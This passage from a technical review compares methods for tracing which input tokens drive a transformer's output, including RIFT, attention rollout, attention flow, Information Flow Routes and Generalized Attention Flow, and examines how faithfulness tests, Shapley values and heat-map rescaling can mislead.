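After the main test, Jin and colleagues compared RIFT with several simpler scores on the same prompts. For all but RIFT and the widest path, the ranges below come from subtracting the differences they report:

| Score | Correlation with replacement effects, lowest and highest set |
|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Widest path | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| Most probable path | about 0.44 to 0.64 |
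| Strongest attention from the answer position in any layer | about 0.38 to 0.60 |
| Rollout | about 0.03 to 0.37 |

Comparing the most probable path with rollout is the best test of the effect of summing. The two methods use the same links, residual weight and products, and differ only in that the most probable path keeps the largest product instead of adding them all. This change raised the correlation by about 0.30 on average. The attention weights in these models evidently contained much of the information about which tokens mattered, and summing obscured it.

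The choice among single-path scores matters much less. The widest path tied with RIFT in four of the nine sets and trailed by 0.04 to 0.06 in the others. Even the strongest attention weight, which ignores indirect paths, closed about 70% of the gap between rollout and RIFT. For these tasks, most of the improvement comes from not adding up weak paths, and tracing a complete path adds less.

Jin and colleagues tested only the standard form of rollout, so their comparison doesn't show whether rollout could do as well with better links or a correction for position.

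### A single jump to the answer position

The sweep can also return the best path itself. For the token that held the answer, this path made a single jump in 94% to 100% of prompts. It stayed at the token's own position for some layers, then moved to the answer position and stayed there. In the Qwen3 models, the jump was at the same depth in 87% of the synthetic prompts, layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. Llama was less regular, with 51% at layer 16 of 28.

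RIFT's way of scoring paths does not guarantee this result. Suppose the answer position's strongest attention to a token is 0.04. A direct jump then has a resistance of 50, plus at most 2 for an extra layer in which the state stays in place. A path with two jumps would have a lower total resistance if both attention weights exceeded about 0.08. Such paths must therefore have been rare for the answer tokens.

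The single jumps fit earlier work on copying. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes a small set of attention heads that find information in a long prompt and copy it into the output. RIFT's jump could mark the layer where such heads read the answer, but Jin and colleagues have not verified this. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that searching for copying may miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason over the text. The answer to every RIFT test prompt was a letter or word in that prompt, so these tests may also miss how a model paraphrases or reasons.

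### What remains uncertain about RIFT

The main open question is why a single path should predict a token's influence. By the chain rule, a token's exact sensitivity is a sum over all its paths, so scoring by one path works only if that path dominates the sum or the other paths hardly affect the ranking. Jin and colleagues' idea that content travels along a few strong paths remains a hypothesis.

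The evidence is also narrow. The prompts were short and mostly synthetic, and every answer was a single token. The 12 scored tokens included a larger share of relevant ones than a typical prompt would. The paper is very recent, and nobody appears to have replicated its results.

The experiment scored only selected words, so it did not test how RIFT treats an attention sink. In a model with 28 layers, a first token that receives 40% of the attention in the last layer has a path resistance of at most 32, because the first 27 links each have a resistance of 1. The direct path of an ordinary token that hardly attends to itself could have a resistance of about 58, even if the token receives 50% of the attention in some layer. A full RIFT map would therefore probably rank the sink first, and a user would have to remove it.

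RIFT does not make maps sharp either. Suppose that, in a 200-token prompt without a sink, one token's best path has a jump with an attention weight of 0.5. The last token's path stays in place, and the other 198 tokens' best paths each have one jump with a weight of 0.005. The important token would score about eight times as high as each of the 198 but would have only 3.7% of the total, and the effective number of tokens would be about 183. RIFT can correct a misplaced map but still leave it diffuse. Like rollout, it gives the same map for every possible next token.

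### Information Flow Routes

A middle option between using one path and using all paths is to keep every path whose links are all strong. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) start from the final state at the output position and keep each incoming link whose importance exceeds a threshold τ. They repeat this for every state that a kept link comes from, until they reach the input. This produces a small graph of the computation behind one prediction. They measure importance as in ALTI, but include the feed-forward networks as separate links.

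An input token stays in the graph exactly when its widest path exceeds τ, meaning that at least one path connects it to the output with every link above τ. With rollout's weights and τ = 0.2, the three-token decoder loses both direct links from position 1 to position 3, leaving four of the six paths. Their products sum to 0.12 for token 1, 0.345 for token 2 and 0.3025 for token 3, so removing two weak links puts token 2 clearly first. At τ = 0.3, however, tokens 1 and 2 both disappear.

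Ferrando and Voita used thresholds from 0.01 to 0.04. On 50 examples, their method took 5 seconds, while an automated search by activation patching, which swaps internal states between prompts, took 8 minutes. In GPT-2 small, the graphs contained many of the attention heads that earlier research had linked to the tasks. They also contained some heads that appeared for almost every prediction, so a graph for one prediction is not entirely specific to it. These heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a contrasting prompt.

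*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) independently tested whether the links that a method selects are enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. On a measure where 0 is best, randomly chosen links scored between 0.68 and 0.75. Information Flow Routes scored between 0.22 and 0.83, and did worse than random links in three of eleven combinations of model and task. A gradient-based method never scored above 0.22. The test concerns the model's components, so a method could do poorly on it and still rank input tokens well.

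Information Flow Routes has done better on input tokens. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed tokens from Qwen3-8B's prompts in order of their scores and tracked how quickly the original response became less likely. Information Flow Routes beat AttnLRP and a perturbation method on all 13 tasks, but on 12 of them it lost to FlashTrace, which also traces influence through the tokens the model generates while reasoning.

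Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, tested a similar selection by switching off the selected links. They followed the 15 strongest links into the answer position and repeated this for four steps back, ignoring the marker at the start of the prompt. When GPT-2 small had to continue a repeated pattern, switching off these links lowered the correct token's logit by 4.42, compared with 0.09 for the same number of random links. They note that the random links carried much less attention, so part of the difference comes from removing more attention.

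Keeping only strong paths may be a mistake when evidence reaches the answer gradually. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a photograph in which the decisive detail was an officer's cap. Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct contribution to the answer, 51st by its best path and 2nd by the sum of all its paths. These paths run through the words of the model's written reasoning instead of its layers, and their links measure what a token adds to a later state, not attention alone. This is one example, chosen to illustrate the method, but it involves many intermediate steps that RIFT's one-token answers did not require.

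## When a spread-out map is accurate, and what the tests can show

Some outputs depend on many tokens, so an accurate map of them has to be spread out. The tone of a film review depends on words scattered through the text, and an answer may combine two facts from different paragraphs. Summing over all paths also works better than single-path scores when a token affects the output through several paths, as in the officer's cap example.

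### Ten words with equal shares

Suppose a two-layer encoder rates a ten-word review and, as rollout assumes, each layer only averages the states below it. After the first layer, state 1 contains only word 1, while states 2 to 10 each contain one ninth of each of words 2 to 10. The output gives each of the ten states a weight of 0.1. For simplicity, these weights include the residual copy.

Every word contributes a tenth of the output. Word 1 does so along one path of weight 0.1, and each of the others along nine paths of weight 0.011. These are the scores that different methods would give, rescaled to sum to 100%:

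| Method | Word 1 | Each other word | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Rollout | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Widest path | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| RIFT | 16.1% | 9.3% | 9.8 |
| Most probable path | 50% | 5.6% | 6 |
| Attention flow | 1.2% | 11.0% | 9.4 |

The most probable path gives half of the map to word 1, which supplies a tenth of the output. RIFT also overstates word 1's share, but by less. Attention flow understates it, because each of the other words can send 0.1 through nine different states while word 1 can use only one. Using all the paths therefore does not guarantee a correct map.

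If each word had reached the output along a single path of the same strength, every method in the table would have given a flat and correct map. Single-path scores can thus represent evidence spread over many tokens. They are inaccurate when influence is split among many paths for some tokens but not for others.

Rollout is accurate in this case because the invented model only averages, but real sentiment classifiers do more than that. On film reviews, where the evidence is probably spread out, rollout had the lowest comprehensiveness of the five methods that Ferrando and colleagues compared on BERT.

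### Repeated facts and combined facts

Distributed evidence also makes the removal tests that researchers use to judge maps less reliable. Suppose a prompt states a fact five times and the model needs only one copy. Removing any one copy changes nothing, so each has a measured effect of zero, although the answer depends entirely on the five together. A map that credits the five copies would have a low rank correlation with these effects.

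When the model must combine two facts, the error is in the opposite direction. Removing either one prevents the model from answering correctly, so each appears fully responsible for the answer, and the two effects add up to 200%.

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, had to handle repeated information when they designed AtMan, the perturbation method that Lan and colleagues later compared with MACS. AtMan weakens the attention that a token receives and measures how much less likely the output becomes. Weakening one token at a time often fails if other tokens carry the same information, which is common in images, where one object covers many patches. AtMan therefore also weakens every token whose input vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the chosen one, which improved its results on photographs. This helps only when the tokens that repeat the information have similar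 input vectors, and a paraphrase of a fact may use quite different tokens.

Game theory offers a more general way to divide credit. The Shapley value treats the tokens as players who join a team one by one. If v(S) is the payoff that a set of tokens S achieves together, token i receives

φ(i) = the average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all orders of joining,

where S is the set of tokens that joined before i. For the fact stated five times, only the first copy to join adds anything, and each copy is first in a fifth of the orders, so each receives 20%. In the two-fact case, only the second fact to join adds anything, so each receives 50%. The shares always add up to the full payoff. Shapley values are also the only scores that combine this property with three others: equal players receive equal scores, players who never add anything receive zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the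 sums of the scores for each game.

### The claim that attention flows are Shapley values

In 2021, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claimed that attention flows are Shapley values. This claim depends on how one defines the payoff. It would strongly support all-path aggregation if it meant that flow divides credit for the model's output fairly.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) set out the conditions in *Generalized Attention Flow*. The players are states in the same layer, such as the input tokens. They all send flow at the same time through shared links, whereas Abnar and Zuidema's method computes a separate maximum flow for each token. The payoff of a set of tokens is the total flow that leaves them. The flow is computed once, for the whole network, and is not recomputed when tokens are missing.

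Under these conditions, the payoff of a set is the sum of its members' flows, so a token adds its own flow whichever tokens joined before it. The token's Shapley value is the average of these contributions, so it equals the token's flow.

By the same reasoning, any list of scores, including rollout scores or random numbers, consists of Shapley values if the payoff of a set is the sum of its members' scores. The theorem covers only how flow is divided. Shapley values for the model's prediction would require running the model on many subsets of the tokens, and the proof gives no reason to expect attention flow to match them.

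Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raise a different objection, that the shares are not unique. If two tokens both have to send their flow through a link of capacity 0.3, the maximum total is 0.3, but either token could supply all of it, so each token's share depends on the algorithm. When they built the same network in two equivalent ways, the tokens' scores differed for every sentence they tried.

### Generalized Attention Flow

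Their own method, Generalized Attention Flow, adds a penalty to the maximum-flow problem. For a flow f through a link of capacity u, the penalty is

−μ · [ln(f) + ln(u − f)],

where μ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as a link becomes empty or full, and it makes the best solution unique. In the example with two tokens and one link, it would give each token half of the flow if their other links were alike. The penalty favours solutions that use every link a little, so one would not expect it to make a map sharper.

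Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tried three kinds of capacity: attention weights averaged over heads, the positive part of their gradients, and the positive part of attention multiplied by its gradient. The attention-only version has no residual term, so it differs slightly from the attention flow of 2020.

They tested the methods on encoders that classify text, masking from 10% to 90% of the tokens in order of their scores. The table shows the average fall in the predicted class's probability, where a larger fall is better:

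| Data | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow, attention | Flow, attention × gradient | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.405 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 | 0.371 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
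| News topics (AG News) | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 | 0.393 |

Rollout did worst of all the methods on four of the five datasets. On the long film reviews it beat raw attention and several other methods, which weakly supports the idea that it works better when the evidence is spread out. But it did poorly on the Yelp reviews, which should have favoured it for the same reason.

All versions of Generalized Attention Flow satisfy the Shapley theorem, so the theorem can't explain why the version with attention and gradients beat the one with attention alone on every dataset. The improvement must come from the better links. The results also show that an all-path method can compete with the best alternatives on encoders when its links depend on the output.

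Azarkhalili and Libbrecht illustrate how diffuse the maps can be with the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart." Attention flow using attention alone spread its weight almost evenly and did not highlight "smart", while the version with gradients highlighted both "smart" and "cute". This is one example, but it fits the earlier finding that attention flow is diffuse.

### Weight on links that the model had removed

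Rollout looks especially questionable in models with sparse attention, where most links are exactly zero. Chen and Nordling (*Explaining RhythmFormer*, 2026) studied a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from small colour changes in face video. In each of its six attention layers, a region of the video attends only to the 40 regions with the highest match scores.

Chen and Nordling combined the layers' attention into 64 × 64 matrices over image positions. In the first layer, about half of the links between different positions were zero, but after six layers of rollout, none of the entries were. About 48% of the weight between different positions lay on pairs that the model had disconnected in at least one layer. They call this multi-hop leakage.

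Only part of the 48% is error, because a pair that is disconnected in one layer may be connected in another, and information can also travel through a third position. The affected pairs had a median weight of 0.0106, compared with 0.0192 for pairs that stayed connected in every layer. If the averages are similar to these medians, the affected pairs make up around 60% of all pairs, so they received less than a proportional share of the weight.

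Chen and Nordling tested faithfulness with a measure called SaCo. They divided each image into eight groups of pixels by score, replaced one group at a time with the average colour, and recorded how much the predicted pulse wave changed. For every pair of groups, SaCo counts the gap between their scores as positive if the higher-scoring group had the larger effect and negative otherwise. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

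| Method | Faithfulness (SaCo) | Share of weight on skin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Rollout | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Attention flow | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Beyond Intuition | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Beyond Intuition is a form of rollout that accounts for how much each token's vector shrinks or grows in the attention block. It then multiplies the result by gradients. Its higher scores again suggest that better links matter.

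Rollout was as faithful as raw attention despite the leakage, so the restored links neither noticeably harmed nor improved its ranking. That leaves little reason to prefer rollout here. With only eight groups, the test might miss errors in the order of individual regions. The test covered one model and 12 people who sat still under controlled lighting.

### A clear win for rollout, with one kind of removal

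*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports the most favourable recent result for rollout. The researchers used a 12-layer vision transformer that classified images of semiconductor wafers by defect pattern. They set pixels to zero in order of their scores and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability, so lower is better. Rollout scored 0.211, the last layer's attention 0.367 and a random order 0.480.

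Combining the layers therefore helped considerably. It also helped on photographs of manufactured objects, where rollout scored 0.770, better than the 0.857 for last-layer attention. These models are encoders, where early tokens don't have more paths than later ones, so the results don't show that the sum would work equally well in a decoder. RISE, which runs the model on 4,000 randomly masked copies of each image, did better than rollout on both the wafers (about 0.09) and the photographs (0.656).

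The wafer result also depends on how the researchers removed pixels. They compared rollout on the transformer with Grad-CAM, a gradient method, on three other classifiers. When they set pixels to zero, rollout scored 0.221 on the transformer used for this comparison, and Grad-CAM scored 0.440 to 0.544 on the other classifiers. When they blurred the pixels instead, rollout scored 0.693 and Grad-CAM's best score was 0.559.

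Both kinds of removal can distort the test. Zero stands for the background in these images, so zeros inside a wafer create patterns absent from the model's training data. The classifier's confidence might then fall because the image is unusual, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Blurring keeps the image smoother, but it can leave enough of a small defect for the model to detect. The researchers conclude that faithfulness is a property of the combination of model, explanation method and type of removal.

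### Rollout's failures in decoders

Rollout did much worse in AtMan's evaluation. Deiseroth and colleagues ran GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter decoder, on questions from SQuAD. To adapt rollout, they appended the answer to the prompt and used only the attention from the answer's positions. Rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan.

Their "precision" is the share of a map's total weight that falls on the answer in the passage, which differs from the ranking measure that Lan and colleagues used on the same collection. The passages averaged 153 tokens and the answers 3.4, so a flat map would score about 2. Rollout's 23.1 is far below AtMan's result but about ten times the score of a flat map.

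A second measure, recall, gives the answer tokens' average score as a percentage of the highest score in the map. Rollout's recall was 53.4%. In a passage that matched all these averages, the top token would have about 13% of the weight. The effective number of tokens could be anywhere from about 8 to 100, so the published figures do not determine how diffuse the maps were.

On photographs, rollout clearly put weight in the wrong places. The target objects covered 56% of the image on average, so a flat map would have had a precision of about 56. Rollout scored 43.6, compared with 65.5 for AtMan. Deiseroth and colleagues found most of the weight on the last two image patches, while the target patches scored on average only 1.3% of the map's maximum. They suspect the causal mask caused this, but the mask should favour early patches. The cause may instead be their adaptation of rollout or the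 model's own attention to the end of the image.

Achtibat et al. and Lan et al. also found that rollout performed poorly on SQuAD. Each group used a different decoder, so the failure is unlikely to come from one implementation.

### Which measures respond to spread

Like Lan and colleagues' ranking score, several of these measures depend only on the order of the tokens:

| Measure | Effect of a flatter map with the same order |
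|---|---|
| Rank correlation | None |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | None |
| Removal of tokens in order of score | None |
| SaCo | None if all groups are in the right order, otherwise it can change |
| Share of weight on the answer | Usually falls if the answer ranks high |
| Share of weight on skin | Can change |

The share of weight on the answer falls as a map spreads weight to other words, but using it as a score assumes that an accurate map always concentrates on the answer. If ten words each supplied a tenth of an output and the answer phrase contained one of them, an accurate map would score only 10%. A low score could therefore mean either that the method spreads weight wrongly or that the model uses many tokens.

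An answer phrase also marks where the answer is in the text, not how the model found it. If a question asks who founded a company in 1912, the model may need "founded" and "1912" to choose the right name, but any weight on those words lowers the score. Deiseroth and colleagues chose tasks of pure information recall to limit this problem. Even so, in one of their examples, AtMan misses the marked phrase entirely and highlights text that seems related to it.

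The same applies to images. On the photographs of manufactured objects, rollout's maps overlapped best with the defects but did worst when the researchers removed pixels. A good overlap shows that a map marks what a person would look for, which may differ from what the model used. Chen and Nordling cite a pulse-measuring model that sometimes responded to red clothing. A faithful map of that model would highlight the clothing and score lower on skin coverage.

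### What removal tests miss

Removing tokens cumulatively, from the highest score down, solves part of the problem with repeated facts. If a map ranks all five copies of a fact first, the answer disappears after five removals, and the map gets a good result. But when the model must combine two facts, removing one already destroys the answer, so the other can rank anywhere without affecting the result much.

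Testing each group separately, as SaCo does, avoids mixing up the effects of successive removals, but it misses repeated facts if the copies fall into different groups. No single removal test handles both repetitions and combinations. Prompts with known repetitions or known combinations would show more clearly which methods handle them.

Weakening a token may disturb a model less than deleting it. AtMan reduces a token's attention scores by 90% instead of masking it completely. In Deiseroth and colleagues' trials on a sample of photographs, full masking always produced maps that overlapped less with the labeled target objects. This overlap doesn't measure how faithful the maps are to the model.

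### How a sharp map can mislead

Rescaling a heat map can hide how diffuse it is. Researchers commonly subtract the lowest score and divide by the range, so that the scores run from 0 to 1. This would turn the three-token decoder's rollout map from (0.3525, 0.345, 0.3025) into (1, 0.85, 0). A reader would conclude that the third token had no influence, although its original score was nearly as high as the others. The pulse study and the wafer study both rescaled their maps this way, so readers can learn little about spread from the contrast in their pictures.

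A map that looks plausible is also weak evidence that the map is faithful. In the wafer study, Grad-CAM's heat maps were smooth and looked reasonable when laid over the wafer. But when the researchers removed pixels in the order Grad-CAM ranked them, the ranking did no better than a random order on two of the classifiers. On one of those two, Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the same corner of every image. Rollout's maps were rougher, with small scattered spots, but the spots changed with the input and mattered much more to the prediction.

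In the ten-word review, the sharp map from the most probable path makes it look as if one word determined the rating, but removing that word's contribution would change the output by only a tenth.

Testing whether a map is too diffuse requires comparing its effective number of tokens with that of the measured effects, after rescaling the effects to sum to one. A map with 40 effective tokens would be too diffuse if the effects were concentrated on 5 tokens, and about right if they were spread over 40. The effects would have to be measured with a method that handles repeated and combined facts, such as Shapley values computed from the model's own output, which take a lot of computation for long prompts.
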